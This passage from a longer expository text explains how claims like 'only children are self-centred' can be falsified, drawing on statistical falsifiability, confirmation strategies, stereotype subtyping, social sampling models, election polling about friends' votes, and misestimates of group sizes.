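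Neyman and Egon Pearson tried to solve this by choosing the rule that is most likely to reject the claim if it is false. But a claim can be false in different ways. If the true share is above half, the best rule for 20 people rejects "exactly half" when, say, 15 or more are self-centred. If the true share is below half, the best rule rejects it at five or fewer. Neither rule is best in both cases, so a critic has to decide which kind of error matters more. Genin concludes that every answer to Popper's question involves some arbitrary choice. This matters less in practice than it sounds, because critics who count the same thing will usually agree about a large sample and argue only about results near the cutoff.

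### Claims that no sample could refute

Genin proposes asking first which claims are falsifiable, whatever rule people use to reject them. He calls a statistical claim falsifiable if, for any chance of error the investigator chooses, at least one method meets two conditions. If the claim is true, the method's chance of wrongly rejecting it never exceeds the chosen level, at any sample size. If the claim is false, the method's chance of rejecting it approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows. Genin also considers a stricter definition, under which collecting more data must never greatly reduce the chance of a correct rejection. He proves that, under weak assumptions, both definitions make the same claims falsifiable.

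His result implies that a claim that the prevalence of a trait lies in a certain range is falsifiable if the range includes its end points. "Exactly half of only children are self-centred" is falsifiable, because any other prevalence will show up in a large enough sample. "The share is not exactly half" is verifiable, since a large enough sample can establish it with as small a chance of error as one likes, but it is not falsifiable, because no sample of a given size can reliably distinguish 50 per cent from 50.0001.

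By the same reasoning, "at least half of only children are self-centred" is falsifiable, but "more than half" is only verifiable. Nobody arguing about only children cares whether the share is exactly half or slightly more, so a critic can ask the speaker to accept "at least half" instead.

Genin's proof contains a method that suits people who meet cases one at a time, because it lets them check after every case and still limits the total chance of a false alarm, here to 5 per cent. After *n* random cases, the method refutes "at least half" if the share with the trait is no higher than 0.5 − *t*, where

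*t* = √[ ln(π²*n*² / (6 × 0.05)) / (2*n*) ]

| Only children picked at random | "At least half" is refuted if the number who are self-centred is no more than |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 8 |
| 100 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 406 |

With fewer than about 20 cases, no result is enough to reject the claim. A critic who decided beforehand to check exactly 100 people and look at the result only once could reject it if 41 or fewer fit it. The method in the table requires much stronger evidence because it allows the critic to stop at any point.

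These figures require random sampling, so they do not apply when a critic answers three spoilt only children by naming four generous ones. The critic's four are also acquaintances, and may be an even more selective sample if the critic searched for them to win the argument. They do disprove the claim that all only children are spoilt, but they add only weak evidence against the other readings.

### What would refute each reading

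The sentence "only children are self-centred" has five readings, and each requires a different kind of evidence against it.

| Reading | What would refute it | What would leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Every only child is self-centred | One only child who is not | Any number of self-centred people with siblings |
| Most only children are | A large random sample in which clearly fewer than half are | A few generous acquaintances |
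| Only children are self-centred more often than people with siblings | Random samples of both groups that show a clearly lower rate among only children | Any number of generous only children, if nobody has counted the people with siblings |
| Being an only child makes people self-centred | Equal rates among people who differ only in whether they have siblings | Equal rates overall, because another difference between the groups could hide an effect |
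| Only children are typically self-centred | Nothing in particular, until the speaker says what "typically" requires | A survey that finds a prevalence of 30 per cent |

The comparison has the same weakness as "more than half". Suppose researchers question 500 random people from each group and find that 25 per cent are self-centred in both. At the 95 per cent level, the true difference could still be about five percentage points in either direction. This would refute the claim that only children are ten points more likely to be self-centred, but not that they are one point more likely. A larger sample would narrow the margin but never eliminate it.

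The causal claim is harder still to refute. Even after a researcher compares like with like, by looking separately at the city and the countryside of the invented region, a defender could suggest that an unmeasured condition, such as parents' age, was hiding the effect. Genin writes that many causal hypotheses are neither falsifiable nor verifiable in his sense. Researchers can have a method that arrives at the truth as the sample grows, but they cannot guarantee a limit on the chance of error at any particular sample size. He does not consider such hypotheses unscientific. Mayo notes that causal generalisations rest on many assumptions, so a single observation rarely contradicts them outright.

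### Ways of protecting a claim

Suppose a friend objects that her colleague Ruth is an only child and thoroughly generous. A speaker who wants to keep the claim can reply in several ways:

- **Redefining the group:** "Ruth grew up next door to her cousins, so she isn't really an only child."
- **Treating the exception as a special type:** "Her parents were unusually strict. Only children like that are different."
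- **Appealing to a hidden motive:** "She's only generous because she wants people to admire her."
- **Retreating to a weaker quantity:** "Well, many of them are self-centred."

The philosopher Antony Flew gave the first reply its usual name, "no true Scotsman". In his story, a Scotsman reads about a shocking crime in England and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. When he then reads that a man in Aberdeen has done something worse, he says that no *true* Scotsman would. Popper's equivalent is a person who denies that a black swan is a swan, on the grounds that swans are essentially white. Counterexamples can no longer refute the claim because it has become a definition. If generosity is enough to disqualify someone from being a "real" only child, the claim gives us no information about people who have no siblings.

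Appeals to hidden motives also protect claims about people from counterexamples. Popper's example is the theory that all human actions are egotistic. No generous act can refute it, because a believer can always suppose a selfish motive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts his best-known illustration, in which one man drowns a child and another risks his life to save one. Popper complained that Freud's psychoanalysis could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of a forbidden impulse into something admirable, and so could not have ruled out either act. Other philosophers, notably Adolf Grünbaum, replied that Freud's theory does make testable predictions. The complaint applies more clearly to someone who counts selfish acts as evidence of selfishness and generous acts as attempts to conceal it.

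Such a speaker will always find supporting cases. In *Science as Falsification*, Popper remarks that astrology has a "stupendous mass of empirical evidence based on observation", in the form of horoscopes and biographies. Mayo's minimum requirement for evidence is that finding agreement with a claim does not test it if such agreement is very easy to find.

A speaker who retreats to "many" instead is usually making a true claim. The invented region has 360 self-centred only children, which is a lot of people, and "many" has no agreed lower limit, so no realistic survey could refute the claim. Having defended this weaker claim, the speaker may return to the bare generic in the next conversation, where listeners will tend to take it as covering nearly the whole group.

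### When changing the claim is reasonable

Scientists also protect their theories from awkward observations, and sometimes they are right to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how early nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws seemed to predict. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. They used this assumption to calculate where the planet had to be, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Popper accepted the added assumption because it led to a new prediction that could have failed. He contrasted it with Marxists who blamed unnamed counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism without making a new prediction.

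We can judge the reply about Ruth's cousins in the same way. If the speaker means that growing up near cousins makes only children more generous, then only children with cousins nearby should be self-centred less often than those without. The speaker would have to test this prediction on new people, because the idea came from Ruth and was bound to fit her. If it holds, the speaker has learned something about only children. But if the speaker mentions cousins only when someone produces a generous only child, and strict parents when there are no cousins, there is no prediction to test.

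Even a correct exception may not save the original claim. Suppose 400 of the region's 1,200 only children grew up near cousins, and the speaker now says that most of the other 800 are self-centred. That would require at least 401 self-centred people, but the region has only 360 self-centred only children. To make the claim true, the speaker would have to add more exceptions until it left out at least 481 of the 1,200, or about two in five.

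Doubting the counterexample can be sensible too. In the 1960s, biologists believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. Mayo describes how Stanley Prusiner, who was studying a group of fatal brain diseases that includes kuru, kept finding protein in his infectious samples but no nucleic acid. At first he suspected he had made a mistake. But he kept getting the same result, experimenters eventually transmitted the disease to animals, and in 1997 he won a Nobel Prize for discovering infectious proteins. Similarly, a friend who has met Ruth twice may be wrong about her, and the remedy is to get to know her better. Mayo thinks that defending the old belief eventually becomes bad science, though there need not be a precise point at which it does.

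A retreat to "most" or "many" can also be honest. Ordinary generics allow exceptions, so someone who said "only children are self-centred" may never have meant all of them. A critic can check by asking what proportion the speaker means, and then what result would make them drop the claim.

People are also slow to accept a refutation when no one has offered a better theory. Popper noticed that scientists usually wait for one. A critic who shows that a claim about only children is false often has nothing equally simple to put in its place.

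### Looking for cases that fit

Even before anyone objects, speakers may be testing their belief in a way that could not show it to be wrong. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted, and they were to announce the rule once they felt highly confident. A typical student guessed "even numbers that go up by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, was told that both fitted, and announced the guess. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule.

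Many psychologists took this as evidence that people try to confirm their beliefs when they should try to refute them. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied that Wason's students were following a strategy that usually works. They called it positive testing, which means checking cases where you expect to find the property. Someone who proposes 8, 10, 12 expects a "yes" but would learn a lot from a "no".

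Their argument is easiest to see when a guess covers about as many cases as the truth does. Suppose a population has *N* members, the guess picks out *m* of them, and so does the truth. If the guess wrongly includes *x* members, it must also wrongly leave out *x*. Then:

1. A positive test, on a member that the guess includes, exposes the mistake with probability *x*/*m*.
2. A negative test, on a member that the guess leaves out, exposes it with probability *x*/(*N* − *m*).
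3. The positive test is the better one whenever *m* is less than half of *N*.

The groups and traits that people discuss are usually in the minority, so positive tests are more likely to expose a wrong guess. For example, someone might guess that the self-centred residents of the invented region are exactly its only children. The two groups are similar in size, at 1,320 and 1,200. Checking a random only child exposes the mistake 70 per cent of the time, because 840 of the 1,200 are not self-centred. Checking a random person with siblings exposes it 20 per cent of the time, because 960 of the 4,800 are self-centred.

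Wason's task was unusual because the students' guesses lay entirely inside a broader rule, so every example that fitted a guess got a "yes". Likewise, if nearly everybody is self-centred, the speaker has to look at people with siblings to find out that the trait is not special to only children.

Positive testing is more misleading when the speaker also chooses which only children to look at. Mayo quotes a rule from the committee that investigated the psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had invented his data. The rule is that researchers must design an investigation so that facts that might refute the hypothesis have at least as much chance of emerging as facts that confirm it. Someone who asks friends "do you know any spoilt only children?" breaks this rule, and could follow it by asking them to describe all the only children they know.

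### Setting exceptions aside

In 1983 Renée Weber and Jennifer Crocker compared three accounts of how stereotypes change. People might adjust a stereotype a little with each exception, abandon it after one dramatic exception, or put the exceptions into a subtype and leave the rest of the stereotype alone. Participants read descriptions of members of an occupation, such as lawyers, in which either a few members contradicted the stereotype strongly or many members each contradicted it a little. The stereotype weakened more when the contradictions were spread over many members. Weber and Crocker concluded that their results mostly favoured subtyping, with some support for gradual adjustment.

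As an invented example, suppose 30 lawyers each have three traits that could fit the stereotype or contradict it. In one version, ten lawyers contradict it on all three traits, and the other 20 fit it completely. In the other, all 30 contradict it on one trait, and each trait has ten exceptions. Either way, two thirds of the lawyers have any given stereotypical trait, so someone estimating how common the traits are should reach the same answer. But in the first version 20 lawyers match the whole stereotype, and in the second none do. Participants who revised their general picture of lawyers more after seeing a pattern like the second may reasonably have been judging how many lawyers fit the whole stereotype, rather than how common each trait is.

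In 1995, Ziva Kunda and Kathryn Oleson tested how little people need to set an exception aside. People tend to think of lawyers as extraverted. Some participants read about an introverted lawyer and afterwards rated lawyers in general as less extraverted than other participants did. When the description also mentioned the size of his firm, the stereotype did not shift, whether the firm was small or large. People who had not read about him saw no connection between firm size and introversion. The extra detail apparently let participants think of him as a special kind of lawyer.

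This may be more of a problem in everyday life than in the laboratory, because a speaker who knows Ruth knows dozens of such details. Her parents were strict, or she went to boarding school, or she comes from a small town. The speaker can use any of these as a reason not to count her. The speaker could test the excuse by asking whether the same detail would have seemed relevant if Ruth had been selfish.

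This suggests that several ordinary exceptions will do more to change a speaker's mind than a single remarkable one. A friend might do better to mention five only children who are about as considerate as everyone else than one who donated a kidney.

### Moving to reasons nobody can test

Subtyping deals with one exception at a time. People can also protect a whole belief by making it untestable. *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (Friesen, Campbell and Kay, 2015) reports four experiments on when they do so. Friesen describes the experiments, which had 575 participants in total, in an article on the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's website.

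Two of the experiments tested whether people hold a belief more strongly if they think nobody can test it. Highly religious participants who read that belief in God will always be untestable reported stronger religious belief than those who read that science might one day investigate religious ideas. In a study of American adults, the researchers told some participants that they could go online at any time to check President Obama's performance on matters such as job creation. These participants gave less extreme opinions of him, though his opponents softened their criticism more than his supporters softened their praise.

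The other two experiments tested whether people turn to untestable reasons when their beliefs are threatened. Religious participants read either a neutral passage or one arguing that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had removed society's need for God. Those who read the critical passage gave more importance to untestable reasons for belief, such as God being necessary for a moral life, relative to testable ones, such as archaeological evidence. In the last experiment, supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage read a passage that either favoured or threatened their position. Those whose position was threatened were more inclined to call the issue a matter of moral opinion than a matter of fact.

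The religious experiment compares only two messages, so it leaves open whether the first strengthened belief or the second weakened it. The last result also has an innocent explanation, because whether a law is right does depend partly on values, and people naturally remember this when their facts are challenged. But it is suspicious that participants remembered it mainly when the facts went against them. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, adds that untestable beliefs may have psychological value, since people might find it deeply distressing to hold a belief such as "genocide is wrong" open to disproof.

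All four experiments concerned religion or politics, which are important to many people's identity. Most speakers care far less about only children and may concede the point. A parent of four who has always said that only children turn out selfish has more to lose. Judging by the experiments, if a survey found otherwise, this parent might next say that a child *ought* to have brothers and sisters. That may be a reasonable opinion, but it is no longer a claim about what only children are like, so no survey of their behaviour can contradict it.

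### Bad impressions that nobody corrects

Even a speaker who is willing to learn from exceptions has to meet them first. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, starts from the fact that we are more likely to keep seeing people who made a good impression on us. We will probably find out if a good impression was wrong, but we may never correct a mistaken bad one because we may not see the person again. People can therefore end up with too many bad impressions even if they interpret every meeting fairly.

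Suppose a speaker meets 100 only children once each, and 30 of them are self-centred. First impressions are wrong in 20 per cent of cases, equally often in both directions:

| | Self-centred | Not self-centred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems self-centred at first | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Seems fine at first | 6 | 56 | 62 |

The speaker avoids the 38 people who seemed self-centred and gets to know the other 62. They discover the six self-centred people who had seemed fine, but never learn that 14 of the 38 are not self-centred. The speaker ends up regarding 38 + 6 = 44 of the 100 as self-centred, whereas someone who got to know all 100 would have found the true number, 30.

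Denrell adds that a bad first impression is more likely to change if the two people see each other often anyway, as colleagues or neighbours do. If *p* is the true share, *e* is the error rate of first impressions, and *r* is the chance of getting to know someone despite a bad impression, the share that the speaker ends up with is

*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0 this gives 44 per cent, as above. If the speaker cannot avoid half of the people who made a bad impression, it falls to 37 per cent. More first meetings do not help, because each one adds mistakes at the same rate.

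Bad impressions can last for reasons other than avoidance. Kammrath, Ames and Scholer found in *Keeping up impressions* that good first impressions give way to contrary evidence more easily for some traits than for others. Good impressions of extraversion and openness were fairly resistant, including among college roommates, who cannot easily avoid each other. For traits on which a little bad behaviour outweighs a lot of good, plausibly including selfishness, a second meeting may do less to repair a bad impression than the example assumes.

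If the speaker avoids people with siblings just as readily, both groups will look worse than they are. With a true share of 20 per cent, the formula gives 36 per cent for people with siblings, against 44 for only children, so the order is right and the gap is only slightly too small. The comparison becomes misleading when the speaker treats the groups differently. In the invented countryside, 10 per cent of each group is self-centred. A speaker who already suspects only children might give up on them after one bad meeting but allow people with siblings a second chance. That speaker would come to regard 28 per cent of only children as self-centred and 10 per cent of people with siblings, and would no longer see the only children who could have corrected the first figure.

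## Surveys of what people know about those around them

People may never correct a bad first impression of someone they avoid, but they see their family, friends and colleagues repeatedly. Researchers can measure how well people know this social circle by surveying a representative sample and comparing the answers with known figures. They can also test how people answer questions about a whole country, which extends beyond their circle.

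### False consensus and its opposite

In 1977 the psychologists Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would carry a sandwich board around campus, and what percentage of their peers would agree to. Students who agreed gave higher estimates than those who refused, which the psychologists named the false consensus effect. Dawes later defended this tendency. Researchers measure the effect by comparing the estimates of people who hold a view with those of people who do not, rather than with the true percentage, so both groups' estimates could be too high, or both too low.

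Galesic and colleagues list five explanations that psychologists have offered for false consensus, in which people who hold a view think it more common than other people do. The explanations are that people mostly know others like themselves, that their own view comes to mind more easily than other views, that they assume whatever persuaded them will persuade others, that they find it comforting to think others agree with them, and, as Dawes argued, that a person's own view is some evidence about everyone else's. None of these, unless extended, also explains the opposite effect, false uniqueness, in which people who hold a view think it rarer than others do.

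*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* reports an unusually clear case of false consensus, from a study of whether people share the same concepts of animals and politicians. Participants answered questions and predicted what share of other people would give the same answer. They expected about two thirds to agree with them, even when almost nobody did, and guessed higher only when nearly everyone agreed. Two thirds is a sensible starting guess, because Laplace's rule gives that figure to someone whose only evidence is their own answer.

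People can also err in the opposite direction. In *(Mis)estimation of the modal number of desired sexual partners*, about 40 per cent of young men said they wanted a single partner in future, yet none of them thought this was the most common answer among young men. Some may have misunderstood what "most common" meant. When participants in a second study estimated how common each answer was, one partner had the highest average estimate, but they still underestimated its share.

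### From a circle to an estimate

Galesic and colleagues proposed the social sampling model to explain both effects. It has two adjustable parameters. The first, *ρ*, is the share of remembered acquaintances that a person considers similar enough to the population in question to include in the sample. The second, *α*, is the chance that someone in this sample who has the trait comes to mind.

estimate = *α* × (people in the sample with the trait) / (people in the sample)

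In an example with red and blue voters, 60 per cent of the population votes red, and both numbers are 0.9. A red voter is asked what percentage of the population votes red.

1. She remembers her social circle. Out of every 100 people in it, 72 vote red.
2. She realises that her friends are not typical and sets aside the ten most like herself, who all vote red. That leaves 62 red voters out of 90, or 69 per cent.
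3. She recalls only nine in ten of those red voters, which is about 56 out of 90. Her estimate is 62 per cent.

She is only two points out, but partly by luck. In step 2 she deliberately corrects for knowing people like herself. In step 3 she simply forgets some people, which lowers the share of whichever group she is asked about. If asked about blue voters, she would have started from the 31 per cent in her sample, recalled nine in ten of them and answered 28 per cent, which implies that 72 per cent vote red.

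A blue voter's circle is 42 per cent red. He sets aside ten blue voters and then forgets a tenth of the red ones. The two steps cancel, and he answers 42 per cent. The 20-point gap between him and the red voter is false consensus. If people mixed more, so that red voters' circles were 63 per cent red and blue voters' 56 per cent, the same steps would give estimates of 53 and 56 per cent. Red voters would now think their party less popular than blue voters did, which is false uniqueness. With these settings the gap between the two estimates is simply the gap between the two circles minus the ten points that each voter sets aside:

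72 − 42 − 10 = 20, and 63 − 56 − 10 = −3

False consensus should therefore be larger for traits on which friends resemble each other more. To test this, the researchers asked 50 Americans and 50 Germans about ten yes-or-no traits. Six traits showed false consensus in the United States and two in Germany, while the rest showed false uniqueness. The correlation between how much friends resembled each other on a trait and the size of the effect was 0.50 in the United States and 0.61 in Germany. With ten traits per country, neither correlation would be convincing by itself, but the two are similar.

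The model also predicts that false consensus will depend on how the question is worded. In a study of 104 Americans, it was smallest when people estimated the size of their own group (smokers estimating how many people smoke, and non-smokers how many do not) and largest when they estimated the size of the other group. So part of a measured false consensus effect comes from the wording.

### What Dutch adults knew

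The main evidence that people know their social circles comes from a survey in *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2012). The 1,646 participants came from a panel of Dutch households drawn at random from the population register. They reported their own position on ten traits, each divided into seven levels, which gave the true distribution for the country. They also estimated what percentage of Dutch adults were at each level. Three months later, 1,416 of them made the same estimates for their own social contacts, meaning adults they had met face to face at least twice that year.

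The table gives the typical gap, in percentage points per level, between participants' average answer and the true figure.

| Trait | Estimates for the country | Reports about their own circle |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with friends | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Household wealth | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Household income | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Education | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Number of friends | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Personal income | 6.6 | 6.1 |
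| Work stress | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Conflicts with partner | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| Health problems | 17.3 | 8.2 |
| Number of dates | 18.1 | 10.5 |

On all ten traits, people's averaged reports about their social circles were closer to the true national figures than their estimates of the country were. People estimated income and education fairly well but were far off on dating and health.

The large errors arose where most people bunch at one end of the scale. When people estimate the country from their own circle, they shift some of the share from common levels to rare ones. In the 2012 version of the model, each estimate moves halfway from the circle's figure towards an even split, which for seven levels is 14.3 per cent each. Someone who sees 20 per cent of their circle at one level will say 17 per cent for the country, a small change. Someone who sees 70 per cent at one level will say 42, and someone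 who sees 2 per cent will say 8.

Most Dutch adults had few health problems or conflicts with a partner, so participants overestimated how many people had many, and their own lives looked better by comparison. But most also had little wealth and went on few dates, so for these traits participants overestimated how well others were doing, and their own position looked worse. Self-flattery would explain only the first result. For most traits on which the majority was doing well, people who were doing badly made the largest errors. The researchers attribute this to such people knowing more people in the same position.

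A representative sample can produce a correct average even if nobody in it knows anything about their friends, so the close match between the average of participants' reports about their friends and the national figures is weaker evidence of personal knowledge than it seems. For example, about 16 per cent of Dutch adults have a university degree. If every participant had assumed that all their friends were like themselves, the 16 per cent with degrees would have reported only graduates, everyone else would have reported none, and the average would still have been 16 per cent. In another study, 152 people described their circles twice, a week apart, and gave consistent answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

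### Asking voters about their friends

Elections provide a better test, because pollsters can ask the same people how they will vote and how their friends will. If people only projected their own views onto their friends, the two questions would give the same forecast.

Galesic and Olsson lead a research group at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna. According to the Hub's *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025), the question about friends, averaged over national samples, had by January 2025 come closer to the result than the question about people's own vote in eight elections: the American elections of 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2024, the French and Dutch elections of 2017, the Swedish election of 2018 and the Austrian election of 2024. The researchers made this count themselves, and they did not have time to publish a forecast from the Austrian survey before the vote.

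Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, worried that respondents could not keep track of their friends' votes in elections with many parties, such as the 2017 Dutch election, which had 28. Their survey asked respondents what percentage of their contacts who were likely to vote would choose each party. The errors below are averages over the parties, including a category for "other".

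| Election | Respondents | Average error, friends' votes | Average error, own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands 2017 | 2,230 | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Sweden 2018 | 1,963 | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Austria 2024 | 990 | 1.9 points | 3 points |

The Dutch difference is small enough to be chance, although it becomes statistically significant if the "other" category is left out. The question about friends clearly overestimated the Dutch Labour Party, which suffered a historic defeat with 5.7 per cent of the vote. That question had given the party 14.0 per cent, and the question about respondents' own votes had given it 10.2. Perhaps people assumed that friends who used to vote Labour still would. Which question is more accurate can also depend on how one measures error. In 2016 the friends question was closer to the vote shares of all the American candidates taken together, but further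 from the margin between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

CSH gives three reasons why the friends question usually does better. It covers people who would never answer a poll, it captures the influence of friends on undecided voters, and respondents may find it easier to say that their friends support an unpopular candidate than to admit that they do themselves. The third reason means that the results do not quite prove that people know how their friends will vote, because an embarrassed respondent could be reporting their own choice as a friend's.

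In both 2024 elections, a third question, which asked what percentage of all voters would choose each candidate, did slightly better. It had not beaten the friends question in earlier American elections, so it is unclear which of the two questions pollsters should prefer.

### Why pooled circles can be right when each is wrong

In the example with red and blue voters, every circle misrepresents the country. But if a pollster picks people at random, 60 per cent of them will be red voters and 40 per cent blue, and their reports average out to the true figure:

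0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 42 = 60

Red voters know disproportionately many red voters and blue voters know disproportionately few, but these errors cancel exactly in a representative sample, however strongly friends resemble each other. The limit on what one person can learn from a large circle of acquaintances applies to each respondent separately, so it does not apply to a pool of respondents chosen at random.

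The friends question also softens the effect of a bad sample. Suppose red voters are keener to answer polls and make up 80 per cent of the respondents. Asking about their own votes gives 80 per cent red, an error of 20 points. Asking about their friends gives 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 42 = 66 per cent, an error of only 6. In general, if *s* is the share of red voters in the sample, *p* their share in the population and *h* the Coleman index of how far friends resemble each other (0.3 here), then

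error of the friends question = *h* × (*s* − *p*)

Asking people about their friends reduces the sampling bias only if those friends are typical of the population. If a survey of the invented region reached only city residents, and all their friends lived in the city too, it would overestimate the share of self-centred only children whether it asked people about themselves or about their friends.

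Someone who generalises from acquaintances draws on only one social circle, so other circles' errors cannot offset its own. Asking ten friends helps less than it seems to, because they are likely to err in the same direction.

### Checking with the friends themselves

Giese and Hoffmann (2023), in *Socializing social sampling models*, also questioned the friends themselves, which none of these surveys did. They studied a whole year group, the 112 first-year psychology students at the University of Konstanz, who might know each other. In November, 108 of them reported their own drinking, study hours, income, meat eating and so on, estimated the same things for their year and for their acquaintances in it, and marked which of the others they knew. In May, 104 answered again. The researchers could compare what each student believed about their acquaintances with what those acquaintances had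 reported.

Students' beliefs about their acquaintances were barely related to what the acquaintances reported, with a median correlation of 0.13. The correlation between those beliefs and the students' own behaviour was 0.33. Allowing for similarity between friends hardly changed this. In November, students thought their acquaintances had 7.5 alcoholic drinks a week and studied for 7 hours a week outside class, but the acquaintances reported averages of 5.6 drinks and 11 hours. By May, students were overestimating studying instead, guessing 7.2 hours when the reported average was 5.9. Acquaintances misreporting their studying to look good is unlikely to explain this reversal, because that bias would probably not change direction in six months.

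Students' estimates for their whole year group followed their beliefs about their acquaintances, as the social sampling model predicts. The model's assumption that the remembered circle resembles the real one is doubtful. When Giese and Hoffmann fitted several versions of the model to students' real networks, the best version had students drawing on the whole year group, with no preference for people they were close to. A version with such a preference did almost as well, so the comparison does not rule it out.

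This is a serious objection, but the setting makes it hard to generalise. The average student knew about 35 of the others, so their circles overlapped heavily and may have differed too little for anyone to notice. Students counted as knowing someone after only one long conversation in the past half-year, which tells you little about how much a person drinks. They may also have understated their own drinking. The Dutch participants also described family and old friends, whom people may know more about. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt confident accounts of friends' habits, and selfishness is harder to observe than drinking.

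### The sizes of groups

The largest errors come from questions about how many people belong to a group. In YouGov polls, Americans estimated on average that 30 per cent of adults are gay or lesbian and another 29 per cent bisexual. The true figures are about 3 and 4 per cent. Together, the estimates imply that most Americans are not straight, which few respondents can have believed.

In *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017) point out that people overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones even when judging things nobody fears, such as the share of dots on a screen that are black or of letters in a string that are an "a". People make the same errors about the size of social groups, where overestimates are commonly explained by fear of a group or heavy media coverage of it. Landy and colleagues instead attribute the errors to two habits.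 People judge a share by its odds, comparing members with non-members, and when they are uncertain they shift their answer towards the size they expect shares to be in general.

The second habit can be rational. If the first three trees you see of a new species are enormous, the species is probably tall, but you may have happened to see three unusually tall ones, so it makes sense to guess a height between theirs and an ordinary tree's. Similarly, someone who has never met a Cambodian American may reasonably suppose that there are more of them than their own experience suggests.

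A rough calculation shows the effect of such a rule. Suppose people start from an even split and give the true odds only a quarter of the weight. The odds implied by their estimate are then the fourth root of the true odds. For a group that makes up 12 per cent of the population, the true odds are 12/88 = 0.136, the fourth root is 0.61, and the estimate is 0.61/1.61, or 38 per cent. The last two rows use figures from a recent survey quoted in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (Eminente, Olsson and colleagues, 2026).

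| Group in the United States | True share | Fourth-root rule | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 0.6% | 22% | 21% |
| Gay or lesbian | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Bisexual | 4% | 31% | 29% |
| Asian | 6% | 33% | 29% |
| Black | 12% | 38% | 41% |

The weight of one quarter was chosen to fit these five groups, so the fit does not test the theory, but it shows that a single rule that ignores prejudice can produce errors this large. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition*, tested the idea on 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found that it explained much of the error, far more than theories about particular groups did. Americans made the same kind of mistake about how many people have a valid passport or own a washing machine.

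A general tendency to overestimate small shares may not explain all the errors about particular groups. In *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice*, Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson (2021) asked roughly 600 adults for 25 estimates about Great Britain. The answers were reasonably accurate for vegetarians but far too high for gay people, Muslims and people born abroad. Vegetarians are also a small minority, so the general tendency should have inflated the estimates for them too.

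Experiments with faces give similar results, though researchers disagree about them. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, accept that people overestimate whatever is rare, including blue marbles among red ones. But they dispute a claim by Kardosh, Sklar and others, based on a single experiment, that people overestimate ethnic minorities even more. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that a preregistered replication gave the same result. Participants overestimated the share of Black faces more than that of White faces when either made up a quarter of the display. When 45 per cent of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50 per cent, which a general tendency to shift estimates towards an even split cannot explain. They think this tendency contributes,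 but that minorities also stand out in perception and memory.

People seem to get their impressions of nearby and distant populations from different sources. Eminente and colleagues asked 866 Americans what share of their circle, neighbourhood, city, state and country were people of colour, and compared the answers with census figures. More than 40 per cent overestimated the share for their neighbourhood, and more than half did so for their state and for the country. White respondents who had people of colour in their circle overestimated more often for their neighbourhood and city, but hardly more often for the country. At the national level, how often they saw people of colour in the news mattered more. Frequent followers of the news overestimated less often, and heavy users of social media more often.

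These are correlations from a single survey, so they do not show that social media causes the errors. The totals may also be misleading, because the researchers asked about five racial groups and added together the estimates for four of them. If respondents shift each answer towards an even five-way split, the sum of the four moves towards 80 per cent even if nobody has a false impression of diversity.

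If people estimate how common a trait is the way they estimate the size of a group, which these studies did not test, the percentages they give in conversation are a poor guide to what they have seen. In the invented region, 30 per cent of only children and 20 per cent of people with siblings are self-centred. Under the fourth-root rule, a resident who had observed both groups perfectly would report 45 and 41 per cent. Both figures are much too high, and the gap between them is about three points instead of ten.

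## What online accounts can and cannot show

Few people know more than a few hundred others well enough to judge their character, but anyone can read what thousands of strangers say about their flatmates. Suppose somebody posts that their flatmate, an only child, never washed a dish, and that all only children are like this. Hundreds of people reply with similar stories. These stories cover far more flatmates than one person is likely to have had, but they may not be representative. Each writer had to have the experience, decide to post about it and have the site show the post to others, and any of these steps can favour bad flatmates over ordinary ones.

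### Who posts

Most people who use a site write little or nothing on it. In the four online health communities studied in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, the most active 1 per cent of members wrote 74 per cent of the posts, and the least active 90 per cent wrote under 2 per cent. Pew Research Center (2024) found that a quarter of American adults on TikTok produce 98 per cent of that group's public videos, while about half have never posted. In The Guardian's *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?* (2025), the psychologist Jay Van Bavel writes that a tenth of users produce about 97 per cent of political tweets, drawing on a 2024 review he wrote with Claire Robertson and Kareena del Rosario. In the review's abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*, they argue that the norms people see on social media are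 often more extreme than those they would meet offline.

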